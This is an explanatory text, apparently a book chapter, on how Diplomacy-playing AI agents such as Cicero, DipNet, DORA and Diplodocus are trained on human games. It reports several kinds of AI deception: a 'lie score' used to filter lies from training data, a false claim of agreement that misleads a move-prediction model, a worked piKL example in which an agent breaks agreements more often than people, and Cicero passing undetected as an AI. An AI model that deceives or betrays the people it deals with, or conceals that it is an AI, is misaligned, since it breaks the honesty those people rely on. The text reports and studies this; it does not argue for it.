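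The intent model predicts the sender's orders from all of the sender's conversations up to that moment, but it predicts the recipient's orders from only the conversation between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else. The log contains the recipient's other conversations, but the model's input excludes them because the sender couldn't have known about them when writing.

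Many messages are requests, which are also difficult to label. If somebody asks Germany, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", Germany might well refuse, so a model that sees only the question may predict that the army will stay where it is. That prediction would be useless as a label for a message about moving. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added two invented lines to the end of the history, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." After such an exchange, the most likely order is the requested one, A MUN - BUR.

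These extra lines slightly change what an intent is. An intent is defined as what the two players would do if the conversation ended with the message, but the intent model is given a conversation that ended in agreement, so its label is closer to what the message proposes than to what the sender expected. A request for Burgundy would get the same label whether the sender expected a refusal or was confident of agreement. This is acceptable for Cicero because the dialogue model needs to learn which words go with which plan, and learning that doesn't require a record of what the sender privately thought.

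The trick works because people seldom write as though they have agreed to something unless they have. But when an imitation model relies on this pattern to predict moves in a live game, a false claim of agreement can mislead it. In one test position, a model predicted with about 94 per cent probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had not agreed to this. The model then gave an 85 per cent probability to a convoy to Belgium.

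To check the labels, the researchers wrote down by hand the orders expressed in each of 194 messages, such as A MUN - BUR for the question about Burgundy, and counted how often the predicted orders contained them. With a basic prediction model, they did 77 per cent of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87 per cent, adding the lines of agreement raised it to 93 per cent, and removing turns in which players had probably lied raised it to 97 per cent.

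The 77 per cent is the score of a simpler model, not of the orders that people played, so the test doesn't measure how much worse those orders would have been as labels. The last improvement, from 93 to 97 per cent, is about eight messages and could be partly luck. The test also covers only messages that express an order, so it can't show whether the intent model chose a sensible plan for a message like "I don't trust Russia". It doesn't penalise wrong predictions for units that the message never mentioned.

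### The lie score

The intent model learns from final orders, so lies in the training data can make its labels wrong too. If the data include many turns like the one in which Italy promised support but held, the model will learn that players often don't give the support they promise, and it will label some promises with orders that don't carry them out. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to remove such turns but had no record of who had lied, so they estimated this from how likely the other players were to complain afterwards.

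For each turn, they took a list M of possible complaints, including "you lied to me last turn". They then asked a dialogue model, trained without intents, how likely each complaint was at the start of the next turn. The lie score is:

L(sₜ, Dₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ)

Here sₜ is the game state on turn t, Dₜ is that turn's dialogue, and sₜ₊₁ is the state at the start of the next turn, after everyone has seen the orders. Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | …) is the probability that player i sends complaint m to player j. The formula adds up the probabilities of all complaints in M for each pair of players and keeps the highest total.

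Suppose, with invented numbers, that M contains only two complaints. After Italy fails to help at Munich, the model gives a probability of 0.02 that France sends Italy the first complaint and 0.01 that it sends the second, for a total of 0.03. If no other pair has a higher total, the turn scores 0.03. The score uses the maximum because a single betrayal would barely change an average over all 42 pairs of the seven players, counting each direction separately.

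The score can be high even if nobody complains. A betrayed player may be too angry to write, or may have left the game, but the model can still recognise a situation in which people usually protest. However, the score can't separate a deliberate lie from a sincere promise later abandoned or a missed deadline, since France might make the same accusation in all three cases. This matters less for training the intent model than the name "lie score" might lead readers to expect. In each case the orders don't match the conversation, so the turn is a bad example of how people act on what they say.

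The score is less useful for finding lies in general. If Italy gave France a false account of Turkey's plans and France didn't discover this by the next turn, the model would be unlikely to predict a complaint. The researchers removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores, a cut-off they chose rather than an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy.

### Which model learned from the filtered data

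The filter removed turns only from the intent model's training data. Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero's dialogue model on all the messages except 20,563 held back for validation, and used the finished intent model to annotate every message in the training data. The dialogue model was therefore still trained on messages from the removed turns, so Cicero did not learn to write only from honest players.

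However, the dialogue model was trained on these false promises with new labels. An intent model trained mostly on kept promises should predict from Italy's "Yes, you'll have it" that Italy will support the attack. The dialogue model then gets an example in which a player plans to give support and promises it. The false promise remains in the data, but it is no longer paired with a plan to break it.

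This explains why Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, told Vice that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". Relabelling was one way to do this, but whether Cicero was honest also depends on how it chose its intents and moves.

The newly labelled data contains few examples in which a player intends to attack the recipient and admits it in the message, because people rarely tell a neighbour that they are about to attack. When Cicero planned something hostile and passed this plan to the dialogue model, the input was therefore sometimes unlike anything the model had trained on.

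Cicero also plans with a separate model that predicts how players will move after a conversation. The researchers describe the truthful subset only for the intent model. Filtering the planning model's examples in the same way would remove cases where players broke their word, and an agent needs those cases to learn to predict whether Italy will keep a promise.

### Other labels for human records

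The final result is the easiest label to obtain, since every finished game has one. Results let a model learn a value function and are also used to calculate player ratings. But Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 final outcomes and considered them an extremely noisy guide to the value of a mid-game position. The problem is worse for individual messages, because all of a player's messages in a game share one result. A player may negotiate well in 1902 and still lose because an ally abandons the game in 1906. Li, Ng and colleagues used a more immediate result by selecting dialogue from phases in which players went on to gain centres. This reduces the delay, but a message that slowly builds trust may earn no credit.

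Hidden roles are a more dependable label, where the game has them. A model can learn to predict who the wolves are from the discussion and votes in the first half of a Werewolf game. In the versions of Werewolf and Avalon described earlier, nobody changes role partway through, so the label is correct for the whole game. Researchers must keep the roles out of the input when they train a model to play. Otherwise it would learn to play as a villager who knows the wolves, and it would play badly in a real game without that information. A role also doesn't explain a particular choice. Players on the good side sometimes lie about their roles, and a wolf may vote against another wolf to look innocent.

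Researchers can also ask outsiders to label the purpose of each utterance. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) tags the form, content and intent of each utterance in a cooperative puzzle game. Agreement between the human annotators ranged from fair to substantial, and was lower between the annotators and an automated labeller. The players shared a goal and had little reason to hide anything. In Diplomacy, an annotator would also have to guess whether the speaker was sincere. Such labels, like the negotiation tactics that Li, Ng and colleagues marked in Diplomacy messages, can teach a model when people ask, suggest or reassure, but they are weaker evidence of what someone was planning.

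Players are in the best position to label deception in their own games. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) gathered 17,289 messages from Diplomacy players. The sender of each message marked whether it was meant to be truthful, and the recipient marked whether it seemed so. A model can learn from these labels both to detect lies and to predict which lies people believe, so the data could help train either a lie detector or a better liar. The dataset also includes the players' scores, so researchers can examine whether people lie more when they are ahead.

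The sender's mark records the promise as truthful if Italy's player meant to help at Munich and later changed their mind, and as a lie if the player never meant to help. Cicero's lie score can't separate these cases. But this collection has only about one message for every 750 in the WebDiplomacy corpus, and a true-or-false mark doesn't show which orders the sender had in mind. The marked messages might be more useful for testing the lie score than for training, since researchers could check whether the score is higher for turns in which senders admitted lying.

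Longer explanations contain more of a player's reasoning. Training on notes like those from the InMind-Avalon sessions could teach a model to produce reasoning before it speaks. With only one player's notes, though, it would mostly learn how that player explains things.

Outside games, parties to a negotiation sometimes publish explanations of what they want. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) builds a game from position papers that the parties submitted. A language model extracts the outcomes each party most wants to secure and most wants to avoid, merges differently worded versions of the same issue into a shared list of goals, and links these goals to the actions that would support them. The game includes a score for how much each party cares about each goal, giving an agent a definite objective that a transcript alone wouldn't provide. But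 position papers are part of the negotiation, so a party that expects to make concessions has a reason to ask for more than it needs. An agent playing for the resulting scores might hold out for demands that the real party was ready to drop.

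## Imitating human moves and messages

Imitation learning treats moves and messages in almost the same way. A player's moves for a turn are a sequence of orders, one per unit, and a message is a sequence of tokens. In both cases, training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

J = Σᵢ Σₖ log p(cᵢₖ | xᵢ, cᵢ₁, …, cᵢ,ₖ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the situation in the i-th example, and cᵢₖ is the k-th order or token the human chose. The sum is the imitation penalty with its sign reversed. Suppose a model gives a player's three orders probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the earlier orders. The whole set has a probability of 0.36 and adds log 0.36, or about −1.02, to the sum. Researchers use the same objective when they fine-tune newer language models on Diplomacy messages, as Li, Ng and colleagues did.

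Models trained to imitate humans beat the older rule-based programs at no-press Diplomacy, but expert players beat these models easily. The messages that imitation-trained models write contain too many mistakes to send unchecked.

### How DipNet chooses orders

DipNet's input includes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of 81 locations: the 75 provinces and six separate coastlines. Each vector records the terrain, any unit there and its owner, any unit that has to retreat, and who owns the supply centre. A second set of vectors describes the previous orders, including who helped whom. For example, if an army in Marseille supported a move from Paris to Burgundy, the vector for Marseille records the army's owner, the power it helped and the power the attack threatened. Paquette and colleagues found that the orders from the last movement turn were enough to infer the current relationships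 between powers.

An encoder then combines this information across the map, which it treats as a graph with links between neighbouring provinces. Each layer mixes a province's vector with those of its neighbours. After one layer, the vector for Munich includes information about Burgundy and Tyrolia, and after two it also includes information about their neighbours. DipNet has 16 layers, but a version with eight was almost as accurate, possibly because eight steps are enough to cross the map. The encoder also takes into account the season and which power DipNet is playing.

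A decoder writes the orders one at a time, moving roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right so that orders for nearby units are close together in the sequence. Each choice depends on the orders already written, because Marseille's support for an attack from Paris is useless if Paris is holding. A mask removes illegal orders.

In games it had not trained on, DipNet predicted 61.3 per cent of single orders when given the correct preceding orders. The figure fell to 47.5 per cent when it had to build on its own earlier predictions, because one departure from the human's plan can change the orders that follow. DipNet predicted 23.5 per cent of complete order sets. A version trained with access to the legal orders but not the board still predicted 47.8 per cent of single orders when given the correct preceding ones, so general habits of play account for much of DipNet's score on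 single orders. But that version predicted only 14.7 per cent of complete sets.

### DipNet's games and the effect of self-play

Paquette and colleagues also tested DipNet in games where one agent faced six copies of another. One DipNet won 74.8 per cent of its games against six DumbBots, which score provinces by fixed rules, and 28.9 per cent against six copies of Albert, the strongest rule-based program at the time. If all seven players were equally strong, each would win at most about 14 per cent of games. One Albert won 5.8 per cent of its games against six DipNets.

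The researchers then trained a copy of DipNet further through self-play, rewarding it for capturing centres and for the final result. The two versions' overall ratings were too close to show which was stronger. However, a self-play agent won 14.0 per cent of games against six imitation agents, while an imitation agent won 6.2 per cent against six self-play agents, so self-play may have made the agent somewhat stronger.

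It also weakened cooperation. The researchers counted how many support orders backed another power's unit, and how many of those were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them.

| Players | Support orders that helped another power | Share of this help that was effective |
|---|---|---|
| People in no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People in press games | 14.4% | 23.6% |
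| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often, but the share of this support that made a difference fell by about half. In self-play, each copy of the agent learns to gain centres for itself, so training does little to preserve the human habits that make support effective.

Human players who could talk supported each other about as often as those who couldn't, but their support was three times as likely to matter. DipNet learned from many moves that players had arranged in conversations missing from its training data, so it could copy their support orders but had no way to arrange support with other players.

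### Why low accuracy can go with competent play

A model that gets fewer than one in four complete order sets right is not necessarily a poor player. Its score is low partly because a single wrong order makes the whole set wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got 61.3 per cent of individual orders right would match all five orders of a five-unit power only about 9 per cent of the time.

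Many of these mismatches are also harmless. A fleet far from any enemy can hold, or support a neighbour that nobody is attacking, with the same result. In other positions, two different plans are equally good, and players choose between them by temperament or because of something an ally wrote. Without the messages, even a perfect model of human play couldn't predict which plan a player would choose.

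Human moves are also hard to predict exactly in games without negotiation. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that a chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 per cent of such players' moves. Their own Go model predicted 57.8 per cent of professional players' moves.

Playing strength can also change a lot with little change in accuracy. Most no-press agents after DipNet kept a similar design, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). For one of these agents, Gray, Lerer and colleagues improved the network and trained it only on the moves of players with above-average ratings (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). Accuracy on single orders rose from 60.5 to 62.9 per cent,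 though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the training data changed. Against six copies of DipNet, the new network scored about 20 per cent, where an equal player would score 14.3.

Accuracy counts every order equally, but a single order may decide a game. A model that matches people on 20 routine orders but leaves its capital undefended will score well on accuracy and still lose. Jacob and colleagues also tested two agents trained through self-play, a method that had produced strong no-press results, and the agents matched only 29.1 and 37.8 per cent of people's orders. Accuracy is therefore useful for judging how well a model predicts other players, but researchers can only measure how well it plays by testing it in games.

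### Training a model to write messages

Cicero's dialogue model started as R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained to restore damaged passages of internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on the WebDiplomacy corpus, using 256 graphics processors, and gave it 109 extra tokens for powers, places and other common terms. The model writes a message one token at a time, picking each at random from the most likely tokens, which together account for 90 per cent of the probability. It can therefore write different messages for the same situation.

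The researchers compared three versions of the model. The first, the language model alone, saw only the earlier dialogue. The second also saw the game state, such as the units on the board and recent orders. The third, used in Cicero, also received intents, the planned moves that the researchers had inferred for each message. Two expert players judged unfiltered messages from each version in 126 situations.

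| Model | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people wrote, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

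Perplexity fell by only 4 per cent from the first model to the last, while the experts saw large improvements. This is probably because most words in a message, such as "you" or "support", are fairly easy to predict from the conversation. Only a few words name a province or a power, but whether the message makes sense depends on them.

The researchers could also control what the model wrote by changing the intents. In one position, when England's intent was to convoy an army to Belgium with French support, the model wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When they changed the intent so that England would support France into Belgium, the model generated a message offering France that support.

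The experts co-wrote the paper, although they didn't know which model had written each message. They also chose situations that were interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary turns. Adding the game state raised the number of high-quality messages from 26 to 37, and adding the intents raised it to 47. The last gain is only ten messages and could be luck. There is better evidence that the intents served their main purpose, which was to make messages more consistent with the plan. Even so, the experts rated fewer than four in ten of the best model's messages as notably better than an average player's.

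### What imitation gets wrong

An imitation model tends towards the typical play of the people in its records, which can be an advantage when those people are weak. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a family of chess models that each imitate players of a particular rating. When the weakest versions stick closely to their most likely moves, they appear to play better than the people they copy, because one player's odd blunder is seldom the most common move. But the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games. Strong players seem to owe much of their advantage to calculating ahead, which a model doesn't learn to do just by copying their moves.

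Diplomacy experts found similar weaknesses in DipNet. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of the same agent. Over 35 games, the experts averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNet, and 22.5 per cent against the improved imitation network. Both scores are well above the 14.3 per cent expected of a player as strong as the agents. The experts faced DipNet first, so practice can't explain why they did worse against the improved network.

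Asking the model to imitate strong players doesn't solve the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent that imitated the moves and intents of highly rated players. It scored 4.5 per cent against six copies of Cicero, which plans as well as imitating.

Models trained by imitation also treat signs of an agreement as causes of one. This probably explains why the model predicted a different move for England after Russia gave false thanks for a convoy to Belgium.

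Friendly chatter can mislead the model in the same way. In human games, players who frequently write to each other tend to be on good terms. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent at its basic setting and 50.4 per cent when it sent about four times as many messages. Removing the intents from these extra messages didn't lower the score, so their content seemed to matter little. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference. Cicero's planning considers both what the conversation suggests and whether a move would benefit the other player, so messages alone have less influence on it.

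Imitation also produces contradictions. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move a unit to Venice. After Italy agreed, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy's player, one of the researchers, replied that Cicero had suggested it.

The model is trained to predict a person's next message in a conversation between people. During a game, the conversation also contains the model's own messages, including its mistakes. The model tends to continue in the same style, so one short or incoherent message makes another more likely. The training objective does little to prevent this.

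The model also referred to moves that had never happened and proposed impossible ones. It often miscounted units or centres by one or two, and it was bad at explaining the reasons for complicated plans. In one set of 1,448 messages from games during development, experts labelled 348 (about 24 per cent) as nonsense. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at that rate it would send about 30 nonsensical messages per game, any of which could lose it an ally.

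### Filtering the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues had the model write candidate messages and used several checks, including nonsense classifiers, to reject bad ones. The classifiers learned from damaged copies of human messages. The researchers made some of these by swapping the names of places and powers. For others, they blanked out half of the words and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation, which produced plausible sentences that often got an important detail wrong.

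The researchers also targeted mistakes they had seen the dialogue model make. They created extra examples with wrong numbers, with errors around words such as "can't", and with poor explanations after words such as "because". To imitate replies that don't follow from the conversation, they removed up to three earlier messages and left the reply unchanged.

Cicero uses 16 classifiers trained on these examples. Each estimates the probability that a message is nonsense, and Cicero discards the message if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold. On 362 messages labelled by experts, the classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense.

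They also discarded many good messages. On the 1,448 messages used to set the thresholds, they caught 90.2 per cent of the nonsense but rejected 63.2 per cent of all messages. Since only 24 per cent were nonsense, they must have rejected more than half of the sensible ones. Cicero can write another message when one is rejected, but each attempt takes time, and a negotiation in its league lasted only five minutes.

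A strict filter could also limit Cicero to short replies such as "ok", which pass because they are almost never wrong. The researchers compared message lengths to check for this. Filtering removed most of the nonsense while keeping most of the detail. It shortened the median message by 7.3 per cent, but by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters.

A fluent, sensible message can still contradict Cicero's plan. The intent check uses a model that predicts moves from dialogue to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned move before and after the candidate message. Suppose Cicero plans to move from Munich to Burgundy, but the candidate message says the army will stay in Munich. The message makes the planned move less likely under the model, and Cicero discards it if the probability falls by more than 0.005.

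In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan, this check caught 65 per cent of the contradictions and rejected 24 per cent of the other messages. The 65 per cent is a rough estimate because there were so few contradictions. For each contradiction it caught, the check rejected about 18 other messages. A Diplomacy expert who looked at the rejected messages from five games agreed that most weren't clear contradictions, but he thought the check improved the dialogue because many of the messages it rejected were vague or badly written.

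A message can also hurt Cicero by revealing its plan. If Cicero is about to attack Germany, telling Germany so gives it a chance to defend. The value check is meant to catch such messages. It uses piKL, a planning method that balances expected score against closeness to human play, to estimate how each candidate message would change the recipient's moves. It then calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero carries out its plan against those moves.

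Cicero compares eight candidates in this way. If their expected scores differ enough, it drops the worst three and picks one of the rest at random. The researchers set the cut-off to trigger this about 15 per cent of the time. They didn't have Cicero always send the highest-scoring message because they wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, but they preferred the rejected message the other 38 per cent of the time.

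Simpler rules limit repetition. Cicero doesn't send the same message twice in a turn, or two messages of fewer than 20 characters in a row to the same player. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the rule against consecutive short messages removed 10 per cent.

It is harder to tell how much the filters help Cicero win. In the simulated games against imitation agents, Cicero scored 35.8 per cent without the nonsense classifiers and 32.0 per cent with them. Removing the classifiers let Cicero send more messages, and these opponents responded far more to the number of messages than to their content. The researchers concluded that games against imitation agents may be a poor test of dialogue. The evidence for the filters therefore comes mainly from the experts' judgements.

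Some mistakes still got through in Cicero's league games against people, but no player's messages showed that they thought they were talking to an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero go undetected, and that players were used to seeing similar mistakes from each other.

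## Planning and self-play that stay close to human play

Planning before each move can supply the calculation that imitation lacks, and self-play can teach an agent to judge positions better. In seven-player Diplomacy, though, an agent trained by self-play without any human games did poorly among players with human habits. Researchers got better results by penalising agents for departing from a model that imitates human play, and Cicero plans with the same kind of penalty.

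### Self-play without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. Its networks start out random. On each turn of self-play, a proposal network suggests sets of orders for every player, and a value function estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then looks for policies from which no player would gain by switching, using regret matching, an algorithm that repeatedly gives more probability to actions that would have worked out better for a player. Training makes the proposal network more likely to suggest the orders in these policies, and moves the value function's estimates towards the scores the policies are expected to produce.

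Some of the best moves are hard to find by random sampling. In one position, only two of Austria's possible order sets would drive a French unit out of Tyrolia, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either. DORA therefore takes promising order sets, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps a variant if it raises the player's expected score.

The first test of this method was on a two-player variant in which France faces Austria on the full map under the usual rules. The variant is zero-sum, so there is no room for alliances. Top players of the variant could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. It evidently didn't need human games to learn how to coordinate many units at once. However, an agent trained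 specifically to beat DORA won about 86 per cent of the time, even when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

For the seven-player game, the researchers trained a new DORA agent and ran matches with one agent against six copies of another. An agent as strong as its six opponents would score 14.3 per cent. The other agents included SearchBot, which plans with networks trained on human games. Another agent learned through self-play like DORA, but its networks were first trained on human games, and the original human-trained network supplied its candidate moves throughout self-play training.

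| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six self-play agents started from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored slightly below an equal one-seventh share among six SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply the weaker player. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start. When they put one copy of either version among six copies of the other, it scored only 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on which version was alone. Both versions had the same training method, so they probably scored badly because they had learned incompatible ways of cooperating, rather than because they differed in skill.

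This can easily happen in Diplomacy because a support order has to name the exact move it supports. France and Italy might both do well if either attacks Munich with the other's support. If six copies of an agent have settled on a French attack, a newcomer playing France who orders support for an Italian attack achieves nothing.

### Planning with an imitation policy

SearchBot, the agent that Gray and colleagues built on their improved imitation network, uses human games to narrow its choices and predict later play. On each turn, it lists the most probable order sets for every player, usually five for each unit that player controls. It then simulates different combinations, lets the imitation network play two or three more movement turns, and estimates the value of the final position. Regret matching uses these estimates to find policies close to an equilibrium for the current turn. The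 search takes 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

SearchBot was much stronger than the imitation network alone. The imitation network scored 20.2 per cent against six copies of DipNet, while SearchBot scored 51.1 per cent. The two expert players averaged 22.5 per cent against six copies of the imitation network but only 5.7 per cent against six copies of SearchBot. SearchBot also played 116 anonymous no-press games on webDiplomacy, where it scored 26.6 per cent and ranked 17th of 901 players.

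SearchBot's planning assumes that the other players are also choosing sensibly this turn. A planner that instead assumed everyone else would follow the imitation policy exactly scored 69.3 per cent against six copies of the imitation network, compared with SearchBot's 52.7 per cent, because its assumption was true of those opponents. Against six SearchBots it scored only 11.1 per cent. An agent that relies completely on its imitation model learns to exploit the model's mistakes, which real opponents may not make.

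Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, also started from an imitation policy but used planning to train a better one. Their method samples candidate order sets for a player, tests each against sampled moves by the other six, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. New networks learn to imitate these choices, and the cycle repeats.

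Training can cycle if the agent always learns to respond to the newest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Some versions of the method therefore respond to a mixture of all earlier policies, called fictitious play. The researchers also tried drawing some or all candidates from the original human imitation policy, which limits how far each new policy can move from it.

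The agents beat the earlier imitation agents, but it is less clear how they compare with SearchBot. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes the resulting policy as weaker than agents that search during play. But in the paper's test among a varied group of agents, one version scored 9 per cent and SearchBot scored 7 per cent, each with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

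Both methods use human play to decide which moves to consider, but neither gives extra weight to the more human-like moves when choosing among them. If a move that people make once in fifty games has a slightly higher estimated value than the usual one, the planner chooses it. Jacob and colleagues found that planning like SearchBot's predicted people's moves much less accurately than imitation did, and they developed piKL to correct this.

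### How piKL works

piKL gives each player two aims, to score well and to stay close to an anchor policy, which is a fixed policy trained to imitate people. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and an anchor policy τ, this is:

D(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows as π gives more probability to actions that τ makes unlikely, and it is infinite if π can choose an action that τ gives zero probability.

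Each player then tries to maximise:

U(π) = Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − λD(π‖τ)

Here Q(a) is the expected score from action a, given what the other players are expected to do, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. This means that Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] must have the same value, c, for every action. Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) exp[(Q(a) − c)/λ], and since c only has to make the probabilities add up to 1, the rule is:

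π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[Q(a)/λ]

So an action's probability depends on how often people choose it and on how much it is worth.

Suppose people in some position keep an agreement 70 per cent of the time and break it the other 30 per cent. Keeping it has a fixed value of 0, and breaking it has a fixed value of 1. With λ at 1, the weight for keeping it is 0.7 and the weight for breaking it is 0.3 × e, or about 0.82. Dividing each weight by their total gives a 46 per cent probability of keeping the agreement and a 54 per cent probability of breaking it.

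| λ | Keeps the agreement | Breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

In the middle case, where λ is 1, copying people exactly gives an expected value of 0.30 and no penalty. Always breaking the agreement gives a value of 1 and a penalty of 1.20, for a net value of -0.20. The 46/54 policy is a compromise between the two. It gives a value of 0.54 and a penalty of 0.12, for the highest net value, 0.42.

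Human data is therefore a limited restraint. The penalty discourages unusual behaviour, but the agent will still choose it if the gain is large enough. The penalty completely rules out only actions that people never take. With λ at 0.1, an agent anchored to people who usually keep their word keeps its own about once in 9,400 times. A larger penalty does not make the agent honest either, because it can at most reduce the agent's rate of betrayal to the human rate, here 30 per cent.

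The threat of retaliation may give an agent a better reason to keep an agreement. If the value function has learned that a betrayed neighbour will attack for the next five years, it may rate breaking the agreement below keeping it, and piKL will then keep it more often than people do. This depends on the value function because the anchor policy contains no information about consequences.

In a real game, the value of a French attack depends on what Germany and Italy do, so piKL starts with a prediction for every player. It calculates each action's value against the predictions for the other players, applies the rule above, and averages the result into the predictions. After many repetitions, the predictions settle into an equilibrium in which each player's policy is the best compromise between score and human-likeness, given everyone else's policies. Jacob and colleagues proved that if scores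 are at most 1, the divergence from the anchor ends up no greater than 1/λ. With λ at 0.1, that limit is 10, so even an agent that always broke the agreement in the example would stay within it.

In the Diplomacy experiments, an agent with λ set to 0.1 predicted people's moves about as accurately as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation agent. The same λ removed nearly all restraint in the example because the whole game was at stake, but most decisions in Diplomacy matter much less. If breaking the agreement raised the expected score by only 0.02, the agent would break it 34 per cent of the time instead of 30.

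With λ at 0.001, piKL scored about 5 per cent more than planning without a penalty and was about 6 per cent more accurate. In a mixed group of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9 per cent, compared with 31.3 for the strongest planner without a penalty and 7.9 for imitation alone. The standard errors were 0.7, so piKL's advantage over that planner is small and somewhat uncertain.

Planning can make a model more human-like. Jacob and colleagues added search tied to the imitation policy, which raised accuracy at predicting strong chess players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent and Go professionals' moves from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. Strong players calculate, so a model that also calculates a little describes them better. The researchers found no clear improvement in Diplomacy.

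### Allowing for different kinds of player

A single λ models every player as balancing score and habit in the same way. An extension called DiL-piKL instead picks a λ at random from a range for each player on each repetition, to reflect uncertainty about how much that player pursues score or follows habit. The agent can also use a lower λ for its own move than for its predictions. In the tests of *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the agent predicted players' moves using four λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1. It chose its own move using 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used higher values so that its openings would be more varied and human-like.

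*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It varies λ to model people of different skill levels, then trains a partner for them. The anchor stays fixed, so the agent can't drift away from human conventions.

The Diplomacy researchers also used DiL-piKL in training. They replaced regret matching with it in DORA's self-play method and started the networks from human games. The anchor policy came from about 46,000 webDiplomacy games and never changed. They called the agent Diplodocus and trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 during self-play, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1, so its play had to stay closer to the anchor.

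Training made Diplodocus-High much stronger, and it still predicted people's moves well in about 630 games held back for testing. Self-play agents trained without the penalty became less accurate at predicting people's moves as training went on, even when they had started from human games. Using DiL-piKL during play hardly improved an agent whose networks had learned only from human games, but it greatly improved one trained through self-play with the penalty.

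### Tests against other agents and people

The researchers tested their agents in games with a varied group of other agents and then in a tournament with people. The table shows average scores, with standard errors for the tournament. The standard errors for the games among agents were about 1 percentage point.

| Agent | What it takes from human games | Self-play | Among agents | Against people |
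|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Nothing | Yes | 13% | 13% ± 3 |
| HedgeBot | Its networks | No | 14% | Not tested |
| DNVI | Its starting networks | Yes | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Its starting networks and the moves it considers in self-play | Yes | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Its starting networks and a model of the other players | Yes | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Its starting networks and a fixed anchor | Yes | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
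| Diplodocus-Low | Its starting networks and a fixed anchor | Yes | 29% | 26% ± 4 |

All seven agents used the same network design. In the games among agents, starting self-play from human games helped little if training was then unconstrained, as the results for DORA and DNVI show. Keeping the human-trained network as the source of moves helped more, and the penalty helped most. But five of the eight opposing agents also planned with versions of piKL, so Diplodocus may have had an advantage in those games.

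The tournament is therefore the more important test. The researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. The participants played 200 no-press games, 50 with each of four agents, and every game had six people and one agent. Everyone knew that one player was an AI agent but not which one. Turns lasted five minutes, and games ended at random from the game year 1909 onwards, so nobody could plan around a known final turn. The researchers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion, but hourly pay may also have made some players less determined to win.

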